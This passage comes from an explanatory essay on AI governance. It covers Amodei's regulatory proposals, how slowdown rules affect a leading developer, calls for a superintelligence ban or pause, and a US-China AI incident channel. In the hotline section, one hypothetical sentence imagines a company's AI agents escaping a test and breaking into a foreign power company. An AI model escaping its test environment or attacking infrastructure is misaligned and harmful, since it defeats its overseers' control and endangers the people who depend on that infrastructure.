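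According to Fortune, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the largest companies and help smaller ones. The record partly supports him. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, exempts smaller companies from its heaviest duties. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's own federal proposal of June 2026 would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as opposing broad federal pre-emption and any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company seeking only to protect itself would probably have asked for both.

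Exempting small companies answers the complaint about cost, but whether a slowdown would protect the leader still depends on the rule. If the leading developer were six months ahead, making it wait four months at a capability threshold while others caught up would shrink its lead to two months. Making every company take 50% longer over the same work would extend that lead to nine months. Lawmakers should therefore be more suspicious of a proposal to slow everyone equally than of one that stops whoever reaches a dangerous capability first.

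Governments still need the developers' help, because few other people have trained or tested frontier models. They can use the companies' evidence without letting the companies make the decisions. An official body could set the thresholds, publish the companies' comments and include smaller developers and independent researchers. A common fund could pay evaluators, and any antitrust exemption could expire unless Congress renewed it. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei himself as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

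Some critics think the companies' proposals are too weak, whatever the companies' motives. Representative Greg Casar, who has introduced a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, responded to the November essay by calling again for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party, including China, joined it. Amodei's answer would show how much he opposes a pause because he fears China and how much because he believes companies can build the technology safely.

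### The channel between the United States and China

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a wider dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. In a footnote to his second essay, Amodei welcomed the incident channel but did not say whether either government had used it.

The hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, the Chinese government might mistake it for an attack by the US government. US officials could quickly call to explain the accident, which could help both sides stop the agents. Neither country would have to slow its own AI development or let the other inspect its data centres.

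An agreement to slow down would need much more trust, because each government would have to verify the other's training runs. Amodei wants to combine cooperation on safety with strict controls on AI chip exports to China. Alberto reports that China's Global Times saw Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold the country back. Lau and colleagues report that in November members of Congress circulated a bill that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The two governments may therefore find it easier to warn each other about accidents than to agree on a common pace.
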